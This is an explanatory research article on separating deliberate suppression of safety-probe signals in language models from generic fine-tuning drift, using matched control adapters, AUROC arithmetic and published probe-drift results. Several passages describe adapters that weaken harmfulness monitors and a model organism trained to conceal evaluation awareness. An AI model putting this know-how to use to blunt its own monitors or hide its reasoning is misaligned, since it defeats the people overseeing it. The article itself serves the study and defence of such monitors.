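# Matched control adapters: separating targeted suppression of safety signals from generic fine-tuning drift

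## Suppression adapters and the signals they are meant to weaken

A suppression adapter is a small add-on trained to weaken a language model's internal response to a safety-relevant concept. Researchers then test the model with a detector that picked up the concept before, and get a lower reading. Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because any further training (fine-tuning) changes a model's internal states. Researchers estimate this generic drift by training a matched control adapter with the same settings and amount of data but without the suppression goal. The rest of the drop is the targeted effect.

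A simple classifier can detect harmful requests by reading a chatbot's internal state, for example to tell a question about building a bomb from one about baking bread. Such classifiers are already part of proposed defences. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes some that check a model's output for harmful content as the model writes it, so that a single flag blocks everything after it. If fine-tuning weakens the signal these classifiers read without anyone noticing, it also weakens the defence.

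### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The model's activations are the numbers it computes along the way for a given text. Its weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay the same from one text to the next.

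Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running total that starts as the token's original vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes back to it through another. Information in the stream is not tied to particular coordinates, because one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So if a model represents "this request is harmful" as a direction in the space of activations, that direction depends on the model's particular weights and may differ slightly if the weights change.

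### Probes and how to score them

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that reads a concept from activations. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, fitted one for harmful requests on each of four open models. The training material was XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which the safe ones use alarming words on purpose (a question about killing a Python process, say, next to one about killing a person). Tsatsos ran each prompt through the model, took the residual stream after one layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens. That gave one vector x per prompt, between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers long depending on the model. After putting all coordinates on a common scale, Tsatsos used logistic regression, a standard fitting method, to find a weight vector w and an offset b that best separate the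 two classes. The probe's score for a prompt is then

w · x + b

and a score of zero means that the probe puts the chance of "unsafe" at one half. The score depends only on the part of x that lies along w. If fine-tuning moves x at right angles to w, the score stays where it was, however large the move.

Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On kinds of prompts left out of the fitting, Tsatsos's four probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier using only the prompt's text reached 0.73, so the probes were detecting more than vocabulary. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) also reports AUROC above 0.9 for probes that predict harmful intent before the model starts its answer.

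There is a handy formula for the case where the harmful and the harmless scores each follow a bell curve of the same width. If the two centres lie d′ widths (standard deviations) apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92. Since only the ranking counts, adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. The proportion of harmful prompts in the test set does not matter either, at least in expectation. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) gives both reasons for choosing this measure.

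A working monitor needs a threshold to decide which requests to flag. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are normally distributed around 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A monitor that flags everything above 1 catches 84% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones. This pair of rates is the operating point. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two rates into one number that also depends on what share of requests are harmful. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

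Probe thresholds transfer poorly between datasets, even without fine-tuning. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public dataset. At the default threshold of zero, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful.

AUROC can understate the damage to a monitor, because it averages over all thresholds while a monitor usually runs at a very low false-alarm rate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested harmfulness probes before and after routine changes to a model, including compression and fine-tuning. The median loss of AUROC was only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

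### Features of a sparse autoencoder

A probe needs labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the other end: it is a second, small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units out of many. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a large public release of such networks, write the two steps as

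f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line turns the activation vector x into a much longer list f(x), and the second reconstructs an approximation of x from that list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the number of non-zero entries. Each entry of f(x) is the activation of one unit, called an SAE feature, on that token. In the design McDougall and colleagues favour, the function σ sets any value below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. A feature's activation is therefore zero on most text, and a small drop in its input can take the activation from above the threshold to zero.

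He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features related to refusal in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They took a request for help with hacking into a computer system, followed by a polite refusal, and passed the activations from the refusal tokens through the autoencoder. They treated features that activated often and strongly on those tokens as candidates. Amplifying selected features made the models more inclined to refuse, which is decent evidence that the features have a causal role. However, because the search starts from the model's answer, the features it finds may track refusal more closely than the harm in the request.

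### What a LoRA adapter changes

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights frozen and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is the rank. The model still multiplies the input by W. It also multiplies the input by A, which reduces it to r numbers, and then by B, which expands those into a vector of d numbers. It scales this vector by α/r and adds it to the output of W. The added vector is always a weighted sum of the r columns of B, so a rank-16 adapter can change the output of one matrix in at most 16 independent directions.

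Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter initially changes nothing. This is the default in Hugging Face's widely used adapter library. The multiplier α/r, where α is a constant, sets the strength of the addition. *LoRA Without Regret*, a comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses α = 32, which gives a rank-16 adapter a multiplier of 2. Dividing by r makes the early part of training almost identical at any rank. Higher ranks do better later, when the smaller adapters run out of capacity.

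The person training the adapter also chooses its target modules, the matrices it will modify. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token's vector separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Thinking Machines had better results with the MLP matrices. On one 8-billion-parameter model, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than an MLP-only adapter of rank 128, although each had about 250 million parameters. Adapters of the same size may therefore differ in what they can learn.

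*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of an adapter's trainable parameters for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output widths. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 16 × 8,192 = 131,072 parameters, about 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. The share can be smaller over a whole model. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) put rank-16 adapters on the attention matrices of Google's Gemma-2-9B and trained 17.9 million parameters, 0.19% of the total.

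An adapter with few parameters can still move activations a long way. Prasanth K trained adapters on 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, with no safety purpose, and measured how far the residual stream moved from that of the original model. At rank 16, the average length of the change was 19 at layer 5 and 321 at layer 38, and every coordinate of the stream changed. Rank 16 limits the update to each matrix to 16 directions, but the stream as a whole can change in more directions because many matrices write to it and every later layer works on an input that has already changed.

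### Why anyone would weaken a safety signal

A suppression adapter is a LoRA adapter trained to weaken a chosen safety-relevant signal, such as the one the harmful-request probe reads. Its purpose is to test whether an audit can detect that weakening. When a harmfulness probe raises no flags, it may mean that nobody asked for anything harmful, or that the probe has stopped working on this model. The direct way to check whether the audit can tell these apart is to run it on a model whose signal is known to be weak. If that model passes as healthy, the audit can miss a probe that has stopped working.

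Researchers call such a model a model organism, meaning one deliberately trained to have a known property so that methods can be tested on it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built one to study models that recognise a safety test without mentioning it. Detectors of this silent recognition ordinarily can't be checked, because nobody knows on which prompts it occurred. Their organism puts a section sign (§) in its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, and its written reasoning mentions being tested much less than before. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the original model wrote that it seemed to be facing a test question in 43% of cases. The organism did so in 20%, but printed the sign in nearly all of its answers.

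Donnelly and colleagues used the sign as the answer key to test ten linear probes and two other families of methods for reading activations, all built on the original model. None recovered the key reliably. The methods may be weak, or the training that produced the organism may have moved its activations away from where methods built on the original model read them. The same doubt applies to a suppression adapter. An organism with a "weakened harmfulness signal" is useful as a test case only if its makers know that they weakened that signal, rather than disturbing everything in the model at once.

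### Five meanings of a lower reading

If a researcher fits the harmful-request probe on the original model and applies it unchanged to the adapted model, a lower reading can have several causes. The information may be gone, it may have moved to another direction, all scores may have shifted past a fixed threshold, the model may be worse in general, or the text the probe is run on may have changed. More than one of these can be true at once.

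The word "suppression" suggests loss of the information, meaning that the activations no longer distinguish harmful from harmless requests. According to Elhage and colleagues, information written to the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, so the adapted model must either have stopped writing the distinction or have started to erase it. Loss is the hardest of the five to establish, because a distinction that isn't found at one layer may still be present at others, and a linear probe can miss what a more flexible one would find.

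If the signal has moved, the model still separates the two kinds of request, but along a direction that no longer lines up with w. If the activations for the two kinds of request form round clouds of equal size, turning the signal by an angle θ multiplies the separation that a frozen probe sees by cos θ. A turn of 30° would reduce a separation of 2 standard deviations to 1.73, and the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.89, so even a large turn may reduce performance only slightly. The signal may still be present when the loss is larger. Duan fitted fresh probes on the updated models' activations, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. For a monitor that nobody refits, the practical result is much the same as erasure, even though the model still represents the distinction.

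An adapter can shift all scores without changing the signal. If it adds the same vector v to every activation, every score changes by w · v, for harmful and harmless requests alike. Suppose all scores fall by 1 while the monitor's threshold stays at 1. The share of harmful requests it catches drops from 84% to 50%, and its false alarm rate drops from 16% to about 2%, but its AUROC stays at 0.92. Reporting only the detection rate would make this look like serious damage to the signal, even though lowering the threshold by 1 would completely reverse the effect.

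General damage to the model can also weaken the safety signal without selectively suppressing it. A model trained too hard on narrow data may follow its input less well, which lowers the harmfulness reading. Probe readings for unrelated concepts, such as the language or topic of a request, should then fall too, as should the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

Changed text can lower a reading even when the model's weights stay the same, which makes it the easiest cause to overlook. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports on a monitor whose AUROC fell by at most 0.03 when harmful requests were reworded. Yet of the requests it flagged in their plain form, it flagged only 11% when they were wrapped in persuasive language. Fine-tuning also changes the text if the instrument reads the model's own answers, because the adapted model writes different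 ones. If an answer contains no refusal, a refusal feature has nothing to respond to. In a small comparison by Duan, probes reading the response lost 0.08 of AUROC after model updates, while probes reading the prompt lost 0.03. If the updated model writes the responses itself, new wording could explain part of such a gap.

An adapter trained on cooking recipes, with no aim of suppressing anything, can rotate a direction, lower every score or change the style of the answers. A suppression adapter may well do the same in addition to its intended effect.

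## The comparison that isolates a targeted effect

Donnelly and colleagues built their evaluation-awareness organism from the open model Qwen3.5-27B in three rounds of training. They first trained it on 164,470 generated documents, about 90 million tokens, describing a fictional company whose models mark suspected tests with the section sign. The model then printed the sign but also discussed it at length in its reasoning. To remove that discussion, they had another model cut it from the transcripts and trained on 5,000 of the edited versions. The last round was preference training on about 31,600 pairs of transcripts, which taught the model to favour the edited text. Each round used a rank-64 LoRA adapter, which they merged into the weights before starting the next.

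The aim was to suppress the written reasoning, not to defeat probes. Yet the best of the ten probes, reading activations just before the model starts to reason, predicted the sign with a median AUROC of only 0.661 over four sets of prompts. For comparison, Donnelly and colleagues chose layers for twelve neutral directions by the same procedure. The 95th percentile of the directions' AUROCs was 0.692, so the best probe did no better than an irrelevant direction could by chance.

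The experiment can't show that the training hid the model's awareness from the probes. Donnelly and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of harmless text, so nobody knows how the same probes would perform after training on 90 million tokens about something else. They also didn't fit a new probe on the organism's own activations, which would show whether the information is still there in another form. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) makes refitting a formal test, counting a median fall of 0.02 or more in the refit probes' AUROC, with most of the changes negative, as a real loss. Donnelly and colleagues kept a copy of the model from after the document stage, but used it only to count words in its reasoning.

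Some evidence counts against erasure. A direction built on the base model from 16 pairs of prompts contrasting tests with real use still controls the sign. Adding it to the organism's activations raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 41% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Subtracting it cut the share from 12% to 0.2% on a set of prompts with test-like cues. As a probe, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, which is no better than chance. A direction can evidently influence the model's behavior even when it doesn't separate prompts that produce the sign from prompts that don't.

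The probes and the sign may also track different things. The organism tended to print the sign when the base model wrote that a prompt looked like a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but printed it slightly less often than usual when the base model suspected the user of testing it (−0.09). A probe that detects the second kind of suspicion perfectly could still score badly here.

Training may also have damaged the organism more generally, though any damage looks mild. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 91.5% to about 88%, and its outputs became two to five times shorter. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two organisms that showed their trained behaviour equally often, but one of them repeated itself endlessly in ordinary chat. The paper also found, in two public collections of organisms, that an organism's results on validation checks predicted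 how well an interpretability tool recovered the trained behaviour. A tool can therefore fail because the organism is damaged.

The result still shows that probes built on the old model are unreliable for this label on the new one, which matters to anyone who keeps using old probes after an update. Determining whether the suppression caused the failure requires a control.

A control would not have been simple to add. The base model prints the sign in fewer than 1% of its answers, and training on harmless text would not teach a model to print it, so neither model has an AUROC against the sign. The comparison needs a label that exists for every model, such as whether the instructions before the conversation state that a test is under way. The experimenter sets that label, and it means the same thing before and after training.

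### Three readings, two differences

Take one probe, one set of prompts and three models: the base model, the base model with a control adapter, and the base model with a suppression adapter. Call the three readings B, C and S. Then

generic drift = C − B

targeted effect = S − C

and the two sum to S − B, the drop that a before-and-after comparison would report. Negative numbers mean a weaker signal. The reading can be an AUROC, a detection rate at a fixed threshold or the mean activation of an SAE feature, as long as it is the same for all three models. C and S should be averages over several training runs, since a single adapter also carries the luck of its random seed.

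The three models should also run on the same software and hardware. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asked an unmodified model the same questions on different rented servers, and its scores varied by up to about 3 percentage points. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* uses a stricter check for adapters. With an untrained adapter attached, the model's activations must match the base model's to within 0.0001 at every layer, or the study reports no result for LoRA.

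### What the base model alone cannot tell

With only B and S, a researcher knows the combined effect of drift and targeted suppression, but not the size of either. Any split between them fits the data. The whole drop could be drift, or drift could have strengthened the signal and hidden part of the suppression. In practice, drift sometimes weakens the signal and sometimes strengthens it.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, give a clear example of this comparison, although they measured behaviour rather than activations and were trying to make models safer. They trained LoRA adapters on refusals of jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. They trained control adapters on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts, each paired with the model's own answer. The table gives the share of jailbreaks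 that succeeded on two Llama models, using the adapters trained on the hardest jailbreaks.

| | 3-billion model | 8-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 20.1% | 11.5% |
| Control adapter | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Safety adapter | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Safety minus base | −19.0 points | −9.4 points |
| Safety minus control | −10.7 points | −10.7 points |

The safety training worked twice as well on the smaller model when measured against the base models, but equally well on both when measured against the controls. The exact tie is partly luck, but the apparent gap arose because the harmless training given to the controls made the small model much harder to jailbreak and the large one slightly easier.

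The problem can be worse for internal readings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, once with correct answers and once with subtly harmful ones, at identical settings, and measured how far each version moved along a direction in activation space associated with power-seeking. The model trained on correct answers moved about two-thirds as far as the one trained on harmful answers. If Kaplan had compared the harmful model only with the unmodified one, the whole shift would have looked like an effect of the harmful advice. The model trained on correct answers was no more self-interested in its answers than before, so its shift reflected something other than power-seeking.

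### A worked example

Suppose a frozen harmfulness probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on the base model, 0.91 with a control adapter and 0.80 with a suppression adapter. The control's loss of 0.04 is realistic, because Duan found a median loss of 0.037 after LoRA fine-tuning. The table also converts each AUROC to a separation d′, using AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

| | AUROC | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base (B) | 0.95 | 2.33 |
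| Control (C) | 0.91 | 1.90 |
| Suppression (S) | 0.80 | 1.19 |
| Generic drift (C − B) | −0.04 | −0.43 |
| Targeted effect (S − C) | −0.11 | −0.71 |
| Generic share of the drop | 27% | 38% |

For the same three models, the share of the drop attributed to drift depends on whether the drop is measured in AUROC or in separation, because AUROC is compressed near its maximum of 1. A fall from 0.95 to 0.91 requires a larger loss of separation than a fall of 0.04 lower on the scale, so AUROC makes the early part of the drop look small.

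The right scale depends on how the two effects combine, which is an empirical question. If drift and suppression each subtract a fixed amount from the separation, d′ is the right scale. If each multiplies the separation by a factor, as happens when each turns the signal away from the probe's direction and the two turns are at right angles, the shares should come from the logarithm of d′. On that scale the generic share is 31%. A report that gives a share should therefore name the scale, and preferably give the three raw readings so that readers can calculate the share on other scales.

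### What the subtraction assumes

The formula for the targeted effect uses the control adapter in place of the suppression adapter as it would have been if trained without the goal of suppression, which nobody can observe. The control must therefore drift as that adapter would have. Any difference between the two kinds of training other than that goal also ends up in S − C and is counted as suppression.

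*Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety, has this problem. It compared a model trained to answer with models trained to refuse, to isolate the effect of the training's direction. But the answering model was trained on 1,000 distinct target texts, while one refusing model was trained on 154 and the other on only one. A model trained repeatedly on one sentence may change because of the repetition alone. The study concludes that its comparison can't isolate the effect of direction, and that doing so would require refusals as varied as the answers.

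The other assumption is that the two effects add. The equation S − B = (C − B) + (S − C) always holds, but treating C − B as the effect of drift and S − C as the effect of suppression assumes that the suppression goal lowers the probe's performance by the same amount with or without drift. The two effects could overlap. If drift and suppression both weaken the same half of the signal, each would do less damage when combined with the other than it would alone.

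Both kinds of adapter start from the same base model, and the researcher decides which training run gets which goal. The average gap between them is therefore the effect of switching from the control's training to the suppression training, in any units. The claim that suppression training lowers AUROC by 0.11 more than control training doesn't assume additivity, but the claim that drift caused 27% of the drop does.

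### Subtracting the off-target change

Even a well-matched control may disturb the model less than the suppression adapter does. A suppression goal can pull harder on the weights than ordinary text, and the extra disturbance will weaken all sorts of readings, including the one under study. S − C counts this as a targeted effect. The remedy is to take the same contrast on an off-target signal, a concept that the suppression adapter was not meant to touch, and subtract it:

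second difference = (S − C) for the target − (S − C) for the off-target signal

Say an off-target probe, for instance one for the topic of a request, reads 0.93 on the base model, 0.90 with the control adapter and 0.88 with the suppression adapter. Then

(0.80 − 0.91) − (0.88 − 0.90) = −0.11 + 0.02 = −0.09

Of the 0.11 targeted effect, 0.09 is specific to harmfulness and 0.02 looks like wider damage. In d′, the off-target contrast is −0.15, which leaves 0.56 of the 0.71 as the specific part. That is 79% of the targeted effect, compared with 82% on the first scale, so the choice of scale hardly matters here.

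The base reading of 0.93 cancels out of the formula but is still useful as a check. Under the control adapter, the target probe lost 0.04 and the off-target probe lost 0.03, so general disturbance affects them about equally. If the off-target probe had lost nothing, it would be a poor guide to how much general disturbance affects the target probe.

Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. They use it, for example, to compare the change in wages in a region with a new law with the change in a region without one. It assumes "parallel trends", meaning that wages in both regions would have changed by the same amount without the law. For probes, the assumption is that extra disturbance would lower the target and off-target readings by the same amount.

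The parallel-trends assumption can hold on one scale and fail on another. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that parallel trends in wages don't imply parallel trends in the logarithm of wages, because the subtraction removes only additive influences on the outcome. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) notes that in most applications the estimate also changes with the scale.

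Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the scale stops mattering essentially only when the population can be split into a group in which the treatment is as good as random and a group whose untreated outcomes keep the same distribution over time. Random assignment of training runs satisfies this condition for the simple difference S − C. It doesn't do so for the second difference, because researchers don't pick the target concept at random. They pick harmfulness because it matters, and it may be easier or harder to disturb than the topic of a request.

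The second difference can also subtract part of the intended effect if the off-target signal is related to the target. Refusal and harmfulness, for example, are closely related, so an adapter that weakens one will probably weaken the other. Using refusal as the off-target signal would then make the suppression look weaker than it is. It is safer to use several unrelated off-target signals and report each separately, because a single odd value then stands out.

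### Ceilings and floors

When an AUROC is close to 1 or 0.5, large changes in the model change it only slightly, so subtracting one AUROC from another introduces an error that more data won't fix.

Near the top of the AUROC scale, a loss of one standard deviation of separation, from a d′ of 4 to 3, lowers AUROC by only 0.015. The same loss from 2 to 1 lowers it by 0.16. An off-target probe near the ceiling will therefore seem almost unaffected even when it loses substantial separation. If the target readings stay as they were in the example, but the off-target probe's AUROC is 0.998 with the control adapter and 0.98 with the suppression adapter, the second difference in AUROC is −0.092, and the suppression looks highly specific. In d′, the off-target probe has lost 1.17 and the target only 0.71, so the second difference changes sign. The d′ figure is also uncertain, because with 100 harmful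 and 100 harmless prompts, an AUROC of 0.998 means that only 20 of 10,000 pairs were ranked wrongly.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a control experiment in which probe scores were at or near the maximum. For each of five models, Zolfaghari trained one adapter on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then fitted probes to identify from the activations which adapter was active. The probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on four of the models. Zolfaghari then trained two more adapters on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty, and probes distinguished those with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00.

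Subtracting one AUROC from the other gives about zero. That could mean that training on wrong answers leaves no trace beyond what any two adapters would show, or that both differences are too large for AUROC to rank. Zolfaghari therefore used measures without a ceiling. The direction separating the two control adapters was nearly perpendicular to the one separating honest from dishonest. Removing the control direction still raised the honesty probe's log-loss, which weights confident mistakes most heavily, by 4% to 23%. The two signals are therefore mostly distinct, with some overlap that AUROC could not detect.

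Subtracting the control's score understates suppression when the probe is near chance. Suppose an adapter erases the harmfulness signal entirely, so that the probe scores 0.5. Drift can't lower that score any further. If the control scores 0.91, the targeted effect comes out as −0.41, although erasure alone would have lowered the base model's score of 0.95 by 0.45. Two suppression adapters of very different strength can also both score 0.5 and look identical.

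Gupta and colleagues saw this with their safety adapters. On the smaller model, about 1% of attacks succeeded whether they trained on the hardest jailbreaks or a random selection, which was too low to show a difference. When they mixed harmless prompts into the training, the rates rose to 3.4% with the hardest jailbreaks and 6.8% with the random selection, showing the advantage of the hard examples.

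The practical answer is to choose test prompts on which the base model's probe performs well but not perfectly, and to choose them before measuring any adapted model. If the suppression adapter still pushes the probe's reading to the floor, a weaker version of the adapter, such as an earlier checkpoint, can show how the signal fell, provided the control comes from the same point in its own training run.

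## How far probes move under ordinary fine-tuning

The worked example based the control adapter's loss of 0.04 on Duan's median for LoRA fine-tuning. Other researchers who applied existing probes to models after further training have measured changes from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.05. Anyone planning a control needs to know where these figures come from and whether the training behind them resembles a benign control.

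### Duan's grid of updates

Duan fitted linear probes for four concepts on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The concepts are harmful requests, personal data ("privacy"), high-stakes situations, and "refusal-compliance" (XSTest's unsafe prompts versus the safe prompts that resemble them). Each probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers. Duan fitted five probes for each concept and layer, each on a different random subset of the training prompts.

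The probes then ran unchanged on updated versions of the two models. Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Three were rank-16 LoRA adapters, and three more were the same adapters merged into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter, which runs on a model already quantized to 4 bits. Some quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and fit, each counted as one cell below.

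| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Cells ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Activation-aware quantization | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

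The contrast also holds at other cutoffs near 0.05. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of the quantized cells count as large losses, compared with more than 35% in every LoRA group.

The merged adapters serve as a numerical control. Merging an adapter changes how the computer does the calculations, but the model would stay the same if the arithmetic were exact. The median difference between merged and unmerged versions was zero, and only three cells crossed the 0.05 line in one version but not the other. The loss therefore comes from the trained change in the weights, and a researcher can run a control adapter merged or unmerged.

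For the same reason, the merged rows add no new evidence about fine-tuning. The 720 LoRA cells come from six adapters, three per model. Duan tested each adapter with four kinds of probe at six layers, with five fits each. The 43% therefore describes how six adapters affected many probes, and a seventh adapter might behave differently. The median loss was below 0.05, but in about one cell in seven the probe became nearly useless, mostly for particular concepts at particular layers.

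### Which probes lose most

The next table splits the results by concept. The last column converts the median AUROCs before and after the update into the separation d′. It is approximate because it combines two medians.

| Concept | AUROC before | Median change | Cells losing 0.05 or more | Loss of d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57% | 0.46 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | 36% | 0.27 |
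| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21% | 0.36 |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | 0.29 |

These figures cover all twelve updates and so understate the effect of fine-tuning. A third of the cells for each concept involve only quantization, and 16 of those 840 cells lost 0.05 or more. Among the remaining cells, the share that lost that much is between 82% and 86% for privacy, between 50% and 54% for harmfulness, and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

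The ceiling effect explains part of the ranking. The privacy probes lost 17 times as much AUROC as the refusal-compliance probes, but less than twice as much d′, and harmfulness moves from second place to last when the concepts are ranked by d′ loss. The ceiling also makes the cutoff, a 0.05 drop in AUROC, harder to reach for probes that start high. A refusal-compliance probe that starts at 0.993 must lose 1.2 standard deviations of separation to reach it, compared with 0.27 for a privacy probe that starts at 0.848. Privacy is the most fragile concept on either scale. Its probes lost nearly a third of their original separation, while the others lost 8% to 12%.

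The order of the probes changes again when detection is measured at a fixed false-alarm rate. At 1% false alarms, the high-stakes probes lost the most detection, a median of 12 percentage points, compared with 7 for the privacy probes. At 5%, the privacy probes again lost the most, at 14 points. The 1% figures are rough because each test set has at most about 150 negative examples, so one or two prompts determine the threshold.

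Duan suggests two reasons why the privacy probes are fragile, though the experiment tests neither. First, the probes have to detect a few concrete details in otherwise similar text, and such a fine distinction may lie along directions that training easily shifts. Second, some of the adapters retrained how the models handle personal data.

### Only one of the three adapters resembles a control

The three LoRA adapters in Duan's grid were trained for general instruction following, for refusals and other safety behaviour, and for rewriting text without personal data. Only the first resembles a benign control, but the median of 0.037 covers all three, and the paper gives no separate figure for the first.

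A smaller set of results, from three of the fine-tuning updates, gives a partial breakdown. Harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety training. After privacy training they lost only 0.017, less than half the pooled median. For a harmfulness probe, the privacy adapter is a reasonable stand-in for a control, because removing names and addresses from text has little to do with harmful requests.

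Probes can degrade even when the training is about something else, and the subject of the training is a poor guide to which ones will. Privacy probes lost between 0.13 and 0.15 after each of the three updates, including safety training. Refusal-compliance probes lost a median of at most 0.01, even though the safety adapter had trained the models on refusals.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* compares general and safety training directly, on Mistral-7B. It measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold ends up from the intended rate. On this measure, the error for adapters trained on two safety datasets was five to seven times as large as for adapters trained on general instructions for the same number of steps. Each combination of dataset and training length had only one run, but together with the 0.017, this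 result suggests that 0.037 is more likely too high than too low for a benign control on a harmfulness probe.

### Larger losses from a few hundred examples

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated the refusal-compliance test with the same XSTest prompts, six layers and token position. They used Qwen2.5-7B, which is also in Duan's grid, and the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Their adapters had rank 16 and trained on only 256 or 512 examples from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset. Half the examples taught the model to repeat the dataset's answer to a safe request, and the other half taught it to answer an unsafe request with a short stock refusal.

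Ordinary probes lost an average of 0.080 to 0.098 AUROC across layers and runs on the 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.048 to 0.081 on the 7-billion-parameter model. In Duan's fine-tuned models, the same kind of probe had median losses of 0.001 to 0.010. A few very bad layers affect an average more than a median, which may explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, because none of Duan's refusal-compliance probes fell below an AUROC of 0.70.

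Bakker and Louizos also measured the effect of quantization alone. It lowered probe performance by at most 0.003 on the 7-billion-parameter model. On the 3-billion-parameter model, 4-bit storage lowered it by 0.036 and 8-bit storage by 0.023, mostly at a single layer. A researcher who trains an adapter on a 4-bit model and compares it with the full-precision original could therefore mistake a loss from quantization for drift from training.

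The losses also depended on how the probe represents a prompt. Besides ordinary probes, Bakker and Louizos tested "anchored" ones, which ignore the raw coordinates of an activation and read only its angles to the activations of a fixed set of reference prompts. After LoRA training on 256 examples, the 7-billion model gave these average losses:

- 0.081 for ordinary probes
- 0.003 for anchored probes that read all six layers as one long vector
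- 0.130 for anchored probes that read one layer at a time

The three kinds of probe drift by different amounts on the same adapted models and test prompts, so no single drift figure for an adapter applies to every probe.

Because these adapters were trained on refusals, their losses are only weak evidence about the effect of training on benign text. But they show that a small dataset doesn't guarantee a small change. The runs with 256 examples made only 32 weight updates. Doubling the data didn't reliably increase the loss. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the LoRA runs lost 0.051 with 512 examples, less than with 256.

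### Much more training, almost no loss

Tsatsos tested probes after far heavier training, using the four base models described earlier, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each has a chat version from its original developer and a "distilled" version, which the company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger reasoning model. The harmful-request probes were fitted on the base models, and Tsatsos applied them unchanged to both later versions.

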